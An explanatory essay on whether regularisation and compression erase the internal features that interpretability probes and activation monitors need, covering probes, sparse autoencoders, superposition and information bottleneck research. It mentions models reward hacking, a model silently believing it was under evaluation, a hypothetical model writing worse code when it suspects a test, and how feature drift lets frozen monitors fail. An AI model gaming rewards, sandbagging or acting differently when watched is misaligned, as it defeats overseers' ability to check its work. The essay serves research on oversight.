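# Does regularisation remove the features that interpretability and oversight need?

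## What does it mean for a feature to be removed from a network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs come close to the ones its developers want. Developers first train large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, to predict the next piece of a text, and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Most training also includes some *regularisation*, which is a penalty, added noise or a constraint that favours simpler weights or internal states. Developers mainly use it to stop a network from memorising its training examples and then doing badly on new ones.

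Interpretability researchers try to work out what information about its input a trained network represents. AI companies have begun to use their tools for oversight, for instance to catch a model that is cheating on a task. Regularisation could interfere with this oversight, because pushing a network towards simplicity might remove features that a monitor needs but the network's task does not. It is hard to settle whether this happens, partly because people say that a feature is "gone" in several quite different situations.

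### Representations and features

Each layer of a network turns its input into a vector of numbers called activations. This vector is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. A language model computes one for every token (a word or fragment of a word) at every layer, and nobody can tell what the raw numbers mean by looking at them.

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that a representation encodes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) treat a feature as the result of applying a function to the input, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "to be or not to be". A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If "is written in French" is such a feature, French sentences produce activations further along that direction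 than English sentences do.

A network can compute two features equally well but represent one much more strongly than the other. Lampinen and colleagues measure a feature's strength as the share of the variation in a representation that the feature's value accounts for. They trained a small four-layer network on strings of 32 bits to output both the value of one bit (easy) and whether the sum of four other bits was odd (hard). By the end of training, the network output both perfectly on strings it had never seen, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. A plot of the two directions of greatest variation showed two clusters that the easy feature alone explained. Anyone relying on that plot would have wrongly concluded that the network had not learned the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in strength between the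 two features but did not close it.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and superposition

The simplest tool for reading a feature is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts one property from a representation. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed number, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses probes to detect reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing what the developers wanted, for example by copying an answer key. The researchers ran two kinds of simple code example through a model and subtracted the average activations for one kind from those for the other. The difference is a direction, and activations further along it were associated with reward hacking. Probes built on this signal caught cases that a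 second language model had missed when reading the first model's written reasoning.

After a network changes, researchers can keep using the probe they trained on the original network (a *frozen probe*) or train a new one on the changed network (a *fresh probe*). The two can give opposite results for the same feature.

Probes need a person to name the feature in advance, but a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations and rewrites each representation as a sum of a few of them. A sentence about a Paris dog show might become a large amount of a "French" direction, a smaller amount of a "dog" direction and some unexplained remainder. People or other models then label each direction by looking at which texts activate it.

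The dictionary has to be large because of *superposition*, which means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so if a network stores 5,000 features there, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) surveys the theory, and its smallest case has two features sharing one dimension. Suppose both features are zero most of the time and positive otherwise, and the network stores only the number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h then almost always means that f₁ is active, and a negative h that f₂ is. A reader that can set negative values to zero (a ReLU) recovers both features almost perfectly once they are rare enough. A linear reader can only rescale h, which leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. How well a feature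 can be read therefore depends on the kind of reader allowed.

Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map can decode every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of a representation can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number, so the gap in required width widens as more features are active at once.

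Researchers dispute how much superposition real networks contain. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, argues that researchers, including its author, Cammarata, misread the classic evidence for superposition, which came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of the neuron "poles" examined have one main function. If that holds up, features in large models interfere with one another less than the theory of superposition suggests, and some should be easier to interpret than people feared.

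### Regularisation and the two kinds of compression

The most familiar regulariser is *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. If the decay is one part in 10,000 per step and nothing else in training pushes on a weight, it falls to about 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps and to less than 1% after 50,000, but never quite reaches zero. Weights that help the network do its task shrink too, but the training signal keeps pushing them back up.

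"Compression" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse, and neither kind of compression implies the other. *Model compression* reduces the memory or computation needed to run a trained network. Engineers may delete weights (pruning), store each weight with fewer bits (quantisation), or train a smaller network to imitate the large one (distillation). Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, for example, cuts the memory needed for the weights to about a quarter. *Information compression* is a fall in how much information a representation contains about the input. For example, a network that sorts photographs of handwritten digits might come to record "seven" and lose the slant of the pen stroke, while its file stays the same size.

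### What monitors read

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. Much monitoring today uses only what a model writes and does, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering).

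Developers worry that this source is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has turned from a long-term effort to understand networks completely to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that its GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy "white-box" monitoring, which inspects activations directly.

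One of the team's tools translates activations into text. Anthropic presents its plain-language techniques as a way to detect and guard against unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a translator works. One copy of the language model receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. A second copy, cut off at the layer the vector came from, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to include the information needed to rebuild the vector. The trained translators recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

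During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these translations revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. Nobody can check such readings directly, because the model's beliefs can't be observed. The researchers did find a sensible pattern in the readings, which appeared more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the team rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The translations also contain false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentions.

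According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use activation probes in their products as part of their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's probes use all layers, cover both the user's message and the model's reply, and target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes use one middle layer, cover only the input, and target offensive hacking. Neither system is designed to detect misalignment in the model itself, which is harder and is where oversight might most need to read internal features.

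Retraining, pruning or quantising a model after fitting a monitor to it changes the network but leaves the monitor unchanged.

### Erased, moved and faint

Suppose the monitor stops detecting the feature after such a change. The feature is *erased* if no reader could recover it, because the representations follow the same pattern whether or not the feature is present. It has *moved* if the old reader fails and a new one succeeds. It has become *faint* if it is still present but so weak relative to noise that even the best reader is often wrong.

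A small calculation makes these definitions exact. Suppose a feature is present half the time. Along one direction, the representation is +a when the feature is present and −a when it is absent, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. By symmetry, the best probe answers "present" whenever the reading is above zero. When the feature is present, the probe is right if the reading stays above zero despite the noise. This happens with probability Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probe is equally likely to be right when the feature is absent.

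However, accuracy makes a monitor look better than it is. Most of the cases a monitor checks are innocent, so its operators have to keep false alarms rare. The last column of the table gives the share of real cases the same probe catches when its operators raise the threshold until only one innocent case in 1,000 sets it off.

| Strength a | Best accuracy, Φ(a) | Share of variance along the direction, a²/(a² + 1) | Cases caught at 1 false alarm per 1,000 |
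|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 80% | 82% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 50% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Only the bottom row represents erasure. A researcher with a few hundred labelled examples could show that a feature at a = 0.5 is statistically present, but an alarm based on it would be almost useless.

Without noise, the reading is exactly +a or −a, and a probe gets every case right for any a above zero, even a millionth. Shrinking a feature therefore does no harm by itself. The probe's accuracy depends on the feature's size relative to the noise, so a regulariser that shrinks both by a factor of ten doesn't change any number in the table.

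The "noise" in a network is rarely random in the way the calculation assumes. Part of it is rounding error, and a good deal of it may be other features that overlap with the one of interest. A reader that can identify those features can subtract them, so a feature that is faint to a linear probe can be clear to a better reader. This also makes strict erasure difficult to establish, since it is a claim about every possible reader. Language models have been proved to keep distinct inputs distinct, so a reader with unlimited precision could recover anything the input determines, but the proof puts no lower limit on a.

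Averaging repeated readings also makes a faint feature easier to detect, though it cannot recover an erased one. If a monitor averages n readings whose noise is independent, its accuracy rises to Φ(a√n). For example, 400 readings of a feature at a = 0.1 are as accurate as one reading at a = 2. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their noise is surely not independent and the real gain will be smaller. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar effect, with claims more likely to be true when they recur in the translations of several adjacent tokens.

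If a stays at 2 but further training turns the feature's direction by 60 degrees, the frozen probe still measures along the old direction. It finds only half of the signal there, and its accuracy drops from 97.7% to 84.1%. After a turn of 90 degrees, its accuracy falls to chance, as it would if the feature were erased. A fresh probe scores 97.7% after either turn. A moved feature can be recovered with new labelled examples and an afternoon of refitting. A faint feature needs a better reader or more readings, and an erased one needs changes to the network itself.

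People also make the opposite mistake, claiming that a feature has been removed when it hasn't. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model that has stopped answering questions about a topic may still represent it.

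### Why oversight features might be at special risk

The features that monitors need could be more vulnerable to removal than others, because they may be rare in the training data and may not affect the output that training rewards.

A feature's rarity matters because weight decay acts at every training step, whereas the training signal that sustains the feature comes only from examples in which it makes a difference. Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature's prevalence in the training data can bias how strongly a network represents it, even among features that the network has learned equally well. Some of the behaviour that monitors look for is common. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three widely used tests of agents. Attempts to switch off a monitor are much more alarming and presumably far rarer.

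A feature that has no bearing on the trained output is more likely to be removed, because nothing in training maintains it. One example is the slant of a handwritten seven, in a network that only has to name the digit. It is less clear how many such features a language model has. Almost any property of a text helps to predict some later word, and the features that worry overseers most are those that affect what the model does, so training tends to preserve them. For example, if a model behaves better when it classifies its input as a likely test, that classification affects its output. The features at greater risk are more likely to be those that a model infers incidentally, such as a user's occupation, and those that it learned in general training but that a later, narrower round of training never uses.

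Lampinen and colleagues trained their networks to output the features under study, so their experiments cannot show whether this second risk is real. A test would need a network whose task does not depend on the feature.

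## Does information bottleneck theory predict that unneeded features disappear?

The most direct argument that a network should lose the features its task does not need comes from information bottleneck theory. In this theory, the ideal representation keeps as little information about the input as possible while still allowing good predictions, so it leaves out everything irrelevant. A real network may be far from this ideal, because ordinary training rewards good predictions but does not penalise extra information.

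### Mutual information

The theory measures both the length of the message and its usefulness as *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For two quantities X and Y,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of values. The fraction compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would if X and Y were unrelated. For unrelated quantities every fraction is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0.

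Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a report of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The two correct combinations each have probability 0.45 and the two wrong ones 0.05. If X and Y were independent, all four would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits, so a 10% error rate loses almost half of the 1 bit in the toss.

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021) describes two properties of mutual information that matter for monitoring. Processing a signal can never increase the information it holds about something else (the data processing inequality), and recoding a signal reversibly doesn't change its mutual information with anything else.

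### The bottleneck objective

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines the relevant information in a signal X as the information it provides about a second variable, Y. Y has to be chosen, because the signal alone doesn't determine which features are relevant. In the paper's example of recorded speech, the relevant features are mostly the words if Y is the transcript, and mostly the sound of the voice if Y is the speaker's identity.

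Given X and Y, the method looks for a representation T, computed from X alone, that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the cost of the message and the second is its value for predicting Y. The number β is an exchange rate: how many bits about X it is worth storing to gain one bit about Y. At β = 0 the best representation maps every input to the same point. As β grows, the best representation becomes more and more detailed. (Some later papers attach β to the cost instead, so a large β there means strong compression.)

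*To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) defines the two older statistical ideas behind this objective. A representation T is *sufficient* if it holds all the information about Y that the input X does, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). A complete copy of the input is always sufficient. A *minimal* sufficient representation also holds as little information about X as possible. Most problems have no exact solution of this kind, so the bottleneck relaxes the requirements. T may be partly random, and it may lose some information about Y if that removes enough information about X.

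*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) applied the idea to neural networks, treating each layer as T. On this view, a good layer keeps the features of the input that help predict the output and discards the rest.

### Two bits and a noisy answer

Let *X* consist of two fair bits, *a* and *b*, and let *Y* be a copy of *a* with 10% of its values flipped. The table compares a code that keeps both bits, one that keeps only *a* and one that keeps nothing. Lower scores are better.

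| Code | Cost I(X;T) | Value I(T;Y) | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 3 | Score at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 | 0.531 | 1.47 | 0.41 | −51.1 |
| a alone | 1 | 0.531 | 0.47 | −0.59 | −52.1 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping b stores one more bit without improving prediction, so the best code drops b however large the weight β on prediction is. Keeping a improves the objective only when 1 − 0.531β is negative, which means β must exceed 1/0.531, or about 1.88. Below that, the best of these three codes drops a too, even though the task depends on it.

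The objective also allows codes that record a with errors, and these start to beat recording nothing at a slightly lower β than an exact record does. A formula in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) puts this threshold at about 1.56 for this example. At β = 1.7, the best code records a but gets it wrong in 16% of cases, which makes a faint in the terms used for monitors. As β rises, a goes from erased to faint to clear in the best code, while b stays erased.

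Wu and colleagues found such a threshold in practice too. They trained networks on a version of the bottleneck objective to tell handwritten zeros from ones, after flipping 20% of the labels. The networks did no better than guessing until β passed 3.25, after which their accuracy rose sharply.

Now suppose Y also reveals b, but only once in 1,000 cases, with a blank in its place the rest of the time. Storing b still takes one bit but now provides 0.001 bits of information about Y on average, so it is worthwhile only when β exceeds 1,000. Storing a noisy copy doesn't help, because a copy that holds half a bit about b takes half as much storage and provides half as much information about Y.

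The figure of 1,000 assumes that nothing in the input shows when b will be needed. Suppose X also contains a flag marking the one case in 1,000. The code can then store b when the flag is up and a blank otherwise. This needs only 0.0124 bits on average, all of it information about Y, so b is worth storing as soon as β exceeds 1. A rare feature is therefore hard to keep only when the code has to store it all the time in case it turns out to matter.

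This only partly helps a monitor. A network using the code with fewer bits would represent b only in the flagged cases. A researcher who probed it on ordinary inputs would not find b, and could easily conclude that the network had lost it.

### From small weights to lost features

So far β has been a value that the theorist chooses, but ordinary training has no such setting. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, point out that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, rewards information about Y but does not explicitly reward compression. That amounts to an infinite β, so the objective is the same whether the network keeps b or drops it. When they trained a digit classifier with this loss, its narrowest layer kept about 11.5 bits of information about each image, although identifying the digit takes only 3.3.

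Any pressure to discard b must therefore come from elsewhere, and regularisation is the obvious candidate. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives the main theoretical argument that regularisation can supply this pressure. Achille and Soatto first consider how much information the trained weights contain about the training data. In their model, each weight is a learned value multiplied by random noise, and more noise means less information in the weights.

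Noisy weights make for noisy activations, so a layer with little information in its weights can pass on only so much about its input. For a single layer whose inputs are uncorrelated, Achille and Soatto prove tight limits on the information that the activations hold about the input, plus a term for how much the activations duplicate one another. Per dimension, this total lies between g(α) and g(α) + c, where α sets the amount of noise, c is at most 1 and

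g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)).

The formula is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. As α rises from 0.01 to 1, g falls from 2.3 nats to 0.23. In a stack of layers, the tightest limit also applies to every later layer, because later processing cannot restore information that an earlier layer has lost.

A *nuisance* is a property that affects the input but is independent of Y, as b was in the first version of the example. If a representation is sufficient, the information it holds about any nuisance is at most I(X;T) − I(X;Y). For the code that kept both bits, this limit is 1.47 bits, and the code holds one bit about b. If regularisation lowers I(X;T) while the network still does its task perfectly, this limit falls.

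*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) defines the information in the weights more generally. For one convenient choice of coding scheme, its formula contains the sum of the squared weights, which standard weight decay penalises. The full argument is then that weight decay reduces the information in the weights, which limits the information in the activations and so leaves less room for features the task does not need.

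Each mathematical step is reasonable, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The ceiling is very high: in the result for many layers, it never drops below one nat per dimension, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions always has a ceiling of at least 5,900 bits. A yes-or-no feature takes up at most one bit. The result also limits only the total and doesn't determine which features have to go. Because the ceiling is only an upper limit, lowering it does not prove that anything was lost.

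Weight decay also acts directly on only one part of the formula. Other parts depend on how steeply the loss rises when the weights are perturbed, and shrinking the weights may not reduce that. In networks that rescale their activations at each layer, as most language models do, shrinking some weights can even make the loss more sensitive to a perturbation of fixed size.

For a monitor, the most serious gap between the theory and an ordinary trained network is that the network has no noise. Its weights are fixed, so it computes the same activations each time it sees the same input. Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that, for such a network with continuous inputs and any of several common activation functions, the mutual information between input and activations is infinite for almost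 any choice of weights. It therefore stays the same however weak a feature becomes.

Achille and colleagues avoid the problem by changing what they measure. Their *effective information* is what the activations would still reveal about the input if the weights were disturbed slightly, by an amount that does little harm to the task. This measures the information the network uses. They say other information may remain, since "nothing obliges the network to destroy it", and note that the last layer of an image classifier often holds enough to reconstruct the picture. A probe reads the activations directly, so it can find information that the network does not use. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect networks to stop using b, but a much weaker reason to expect b to become unreadable to a probe.

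### Can a feature that drives behaviour vanish?

One might reply that overseers need not worry about b, because they care about features that drive a model's behaviour, and such a feature could not disappear without changing that behaviour.

This reply follows from the data processing inequality. The output depends on the input only through the layers in between, so no layer can hold less information about a feature than the output does. Kolchinsky and colleagues use this to show that if a classifier makes no errors, every one of its layers must hold all the information about the correct class. Occasional errors lower this minimum only slightly. If a feature is present half the time and a model's behaviour reveals its presence with 99% accuracy, every layer must hold at least 0.92 bits of information about it, out of a possible 1.

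This protects some of the features that overseers worry about most. Suppose a model writes worse code whenever it takes a request to be a test. Regularisation cannot erase the difference in activations between the requests that get worse code and the others without also ending the sabotage.

However, the guarantee applies to a whole layer, or more precisely to any set of activations through which all influence on the output has to pass. In a language model, later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, so the distinction may be stored at a token that nobody is probing. The guarantee also covers only distinctions that show up in the model's behaviour. A model that refuses questions about explosives and poisons in the same words needs only a single "refuse" feature by the time it answers, so a monitor reading the last layers may be unable to tell which danger was involved.

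The argument does not cover features that the network doesn't use on the training data. If b is one of them, the network can lose it without changing its behaviour during training. Removing b affects behaviour only if someone later uses the model in a setting where b matters. An overseer might also want to read b even if the model never acts on it, for example to learn what the model has inferred about a user.

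Losing a feature that matters only in rare situations does change behaviour, but probably not enough for anyone to notice. If the network that needs b once in 1,000 cases loses b and has to guess, half of its guesses will be right, so it makes one additional error in 2,000 cases. A test with 1,000 questions has a 61% chance of showing no additional error. Developers who check a regularised or compressed model by its average score would see no reason for concern, though the missing feature might be the one the model used to tell an emergency from a drill.

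Training can change even a feature that the model uses regularly into a form that a monitor's tools cannot read. Suppose a layer stores two binary features, a and b, in separate activations, and after further training it stores a in one and "a and b differ" in the other. This recoding is reversible, so the layer holds as much information as before and its bottleneck score is the same. But neither activation on its own now carries any information about b. A linear probe fitted by logistic regression, the usual method, gives b a 50% chance on every input, although a nonlinear probe that combines the two activations can recover b perfectly.

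Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that captures the difference. They fix a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. The *usable information* is how much access to the representation raises the average log probability that the best reader in V gives to the right answer. The recoded b has zero bits of usable information for linear probes and one bit for unrestricted readers. Their example is encrypted text, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text but is close to useless to a reader without the computing power to break the code. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to networks, where a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information in total but little that is usable.

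Amjad and Geiger conclude that the bottleneck objective does not measure how simple a representation is to read, because reversibly recoding the representation leaves its score unchanged. Features may still stay fairly simple because later layers have to use any feature that drives behaviour, and each layer does little more than a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear step. Most features in use are therefore probably not as scrambled as encrypted text. But a network can unpack a feature over dozens of layers, while a linear probe has only one step, so the network can use a feature that the probe misses. In principle that feature can still be recovered, though finding a way to decode it could take far more work than refitting the old probe.

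### What does a language model have to predict?

All of this depends on Y, which for a language model is much broader than the name of a digit. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) take X to be the text before a given point and Y to be all the text that follows. This is closer to what training optimises than the next token alone would be, because training adjusts a token's representation according to how well it helps to predict every later token in the passage.

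A longer target can greatly lower the β at which a weak feature is worth keeping. Suppose that b, which might be whether the writer is a nurse, adds only 0.001 bits of information about the next word. If the target is that word alone, b is worth keeping only when β exceeds 1,000. If the target is the next 500 words, and each provides a further 0.001 bits about b, the total is half a bit and the threshold falls to 2.

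The breadth of the target also matters because, as noted earlier, almost any property of a text helps to predict some later word. Concepts that people have names for are especially likely to help, since people name the things they talk about. But a broad target does not guarantee that a model keeps every feature that would help it to predict. Conklin and colleagues describe general training as lossy compression, and when they took several tokens of context into account, they found that representations lost information about both the preceding and the following text. They suspect this happens because both come from the same source, which makes it hard to compress one without compressing the other.

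A broad target may protect features of the model's own state less than it protects other features. People wrote most of the text that models first learn from, and what they wrote did not depend on whether a future model was being tested or hiding its reasoning. Representing deception by people in a story helps a model predict that text much more than representing its own deception does. Features that represent its own deception may become useful only in later training, when the model's actions affect its reward.

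Later training can also make Y far narrower. Suppose a company further trains a general model to sort customer messages among eight departments. The right answer carries at most 3 bits of information. The customer's language, mood, age and honesty all become nuisances, except where they help predict the department. Training on programming tasks keeps more features relevant, but the user's occupation, for example, would rarely help the code pass its tests.

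If Y is narrowed so that a feature no longer helps predict it, training stops reinforcing the feature, but the narrowing does not itself remove it. How much of the feature is lost depends on the length of training and the strength of regularisation. A short run may remove little. With weight decay of one part in 10,000 per step, a weight that receives no other updates still has 90% of its original size after 1,000 steps. The bottleneck objective specifies the best code for a given Y and β, but not how quickly a network would approach it.

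## Do trained networks discard what their task does not need?

Trained networks discard much less information than the bottleneck objective prescribes. Wide networks usually keep enough information about each input to distinguish it from every other, and probes can read many properties that the task does not require. However, some of those properties become harder to read during training, and very narrow networks permanently lose information. Researchers took years to establish this, largely because they disagreed about how to measure the information in a network.

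### Two phases of training

The dispute began with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained a small network and tracked how much information each layer T carried about the input, I(X;T), and about the correct output, I(T;Y). A plot of one against the other is known as the information plane. The network took a 12-bit input, so it had only 4,096 possible inputs, and gave a yes-or-no answer. Its hidden layers narrowed from 10 units to 3, and each unit applied the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1.

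Both quantities rose quickly at first, in what later papers call the fitting phase. I(X;T) then fell during a much slower compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates each update from a small batch of examples. They also linked compression to good performance on new examples. If they were right, ordinary training would remove unneeded features even without a regulariser.

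Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code and then replaced the tanh units with ReLUs. With ReLUs there was no compression phase, and information about the input only rose. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits. Tanh networks also compressed when every update used the whole dataset, so the randomness of small batches could not be the main cause of compression.

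Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, describe the public review of an earlier version of this critique. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe's group tried two more estimators and still found no compression.

### What the estimates measure

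Both sides had to use estimates because the true value is uninformative. It is infinite for an ordinary network with continuous inputs, as the previous section explained. For a finite dataset, it is the logarithm of the number of examples if the network gives each example different activations. Researchers therefore sorted the activations into bins and calculated how much information the bin numbers held.

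Saxe and colleagues showed this effect with a very small model. It multiplies a single input x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, by a weight w and applies tanh. The result goes into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. At w = 1 the inputs spread over all the bins, and the bin number holds about 4.9 bits of information about x. At w = 100 almost 99% of inputs land in the two outermost bins, and the information drops to about 1.15 bits. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh network appears to compress.

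However, tanh is reversible, so anyone who knew the exact activation could still work out x at w = 100. The network has erased nothing, but most activations are now so close to −1 or 1 that a reader with limited precision cannot tell them apart. This appears in the binned estimate as lost information.

A ReLU erases information because it turns every negative number into zero. Yet the binned information in the same model only rises as w grows, because the positive activations spread over more and more bins. The estimate therefore shows no compression in the ReLU, although it does show compression in the unit that loses nothing.

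Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed the studies that followed. Of the 20 entries in the review's table, six found compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. Geiger concludes that most of the estimates describe the geometry of the activations, because they fall when activations shrink or cluster relative to a scale set by the bins or by noise the researcher adds. Two studies that use different estimators can therefore report different results without contradicting each other.

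This makes the estimates more relevant to monitoring, if anything, since a probe's accuracy also depends on how far apart the activations are. But a total for the whole input doesn't show which features have become faint. One experiment by Saxe and colleagues comes closer because it divided the input into a part that mattered for the task and a part that did not. Information about the irrelevant part fell during training, even though total information about the input could keep rising. It fell while the network was learning the task, with no separate compression phase. These finite values depend on assumed noise that the network does not have, so the result shows that the irrelevant part became fainter but not that the network erased it.

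### Weight decay in ReLU networks

In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) argued that fixed bins work poorly for ReLU networks. ReLU activations have no upper limit, and their largest values can differ a hundredfold between layers and stages of training. If the bins cover the largest values, nearly all the activations in a layer with smaller values fall into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead recalculated the bins for each layer and stage, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values.

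They then trained a network much like the original one from 50 random starting points. Some ReLU networks compressed and then fitted, some only fitted, and some did neither. Averaged over all 50, the information in the hidden layers hardly changed.

When they added L2 regularisation, a penalty on squared weights that has much the same effect as weight decay, the averaged results now showed strong compression late in training. The compression was visible even at the smallest penalty and grew as the penalty increased. Uniform shrinkage of the activations cannot explain this, because the adaptive bins shrink with them. This experiment gives the most direct evidence in the dispute that a common regulariser reduces the information in a representation.

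Geiger suggests that networks discard information because weight decay makes many ReLU units inactive. A unit that outputs zero for two inputs cannot help to distinguish them, and if every unit in a layer outputs zero for both, the layer has erased the difference. That can easily happen in a layer of three units, where two inactive units leave only one to distinguish 4,096 inputs. It is much less likely in a layer of 4,096 units, where half could become inactive and leave 2,048 active. Many language models also use smoother units that rarely output exactly zero. Chelombiev and colleagues caution that their networks were far smaller than those in practical use.

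### Measuring without an estimator

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the estimation problem by training networks whose activations could each take only 256 values (8 bits), so that the mutual information was finite and could be calculated exactly. On the original 12-bit task, they found compression in the output layers of both the tanh and ReLU networks and in the last hidden layer of the tanh network. They found none in the hidden layers of the ReLU network. Both sides had therefore observed something real, although changing the number of bins in the older method could still change its results considerably.

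Width mattered as much as the type of unit. A layer of d units with k bits each has 2^(kd) possible states. Lorenzen and colleagues trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits with a final hidden layer of two units. At 8 bits per unit, that layer has 65,536 states for a dataset of 70,000 images, so some images had to share a state. This network showed small compression phases, but it reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks passed 95%, and their hidden layers kept the maximum possible information throughout training, even at 8 bits, where a layer of just 16 units has 2^128 states.

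In a network of practical width, the total information about the input usually stays at its maximum whether or not a particular feature has become hard to read.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different representations at their last token in a decoder-only transformer. Most chatbots use this design, in which a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

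The theorem assumes that the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite. It also assumes that the network's operations are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. Common smooth activation functions meet this condition, but ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero. The initial weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1 and batches of any size.

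The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and the squared distance between their representations as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts collide wherever h is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ at an early token, for example, one can set an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to copy that token's identity to the last position. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one.

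Nikolaou and colleagues also rule out the possibility that training moves the weights onto the curve. They show that a gradient step is reversible in the neighbourhood of almost every setting of the weights, so it can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so all the collision sets together still have no volume. Weight decay seems unlikely to invalidate this argument, since multiplying every weight by 0.9999 is also reversible.

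The researchers also searched for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts whose last-token representations are within one millionth of each other. They compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found none. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. For two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest representations and added every possible next token to each. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model.

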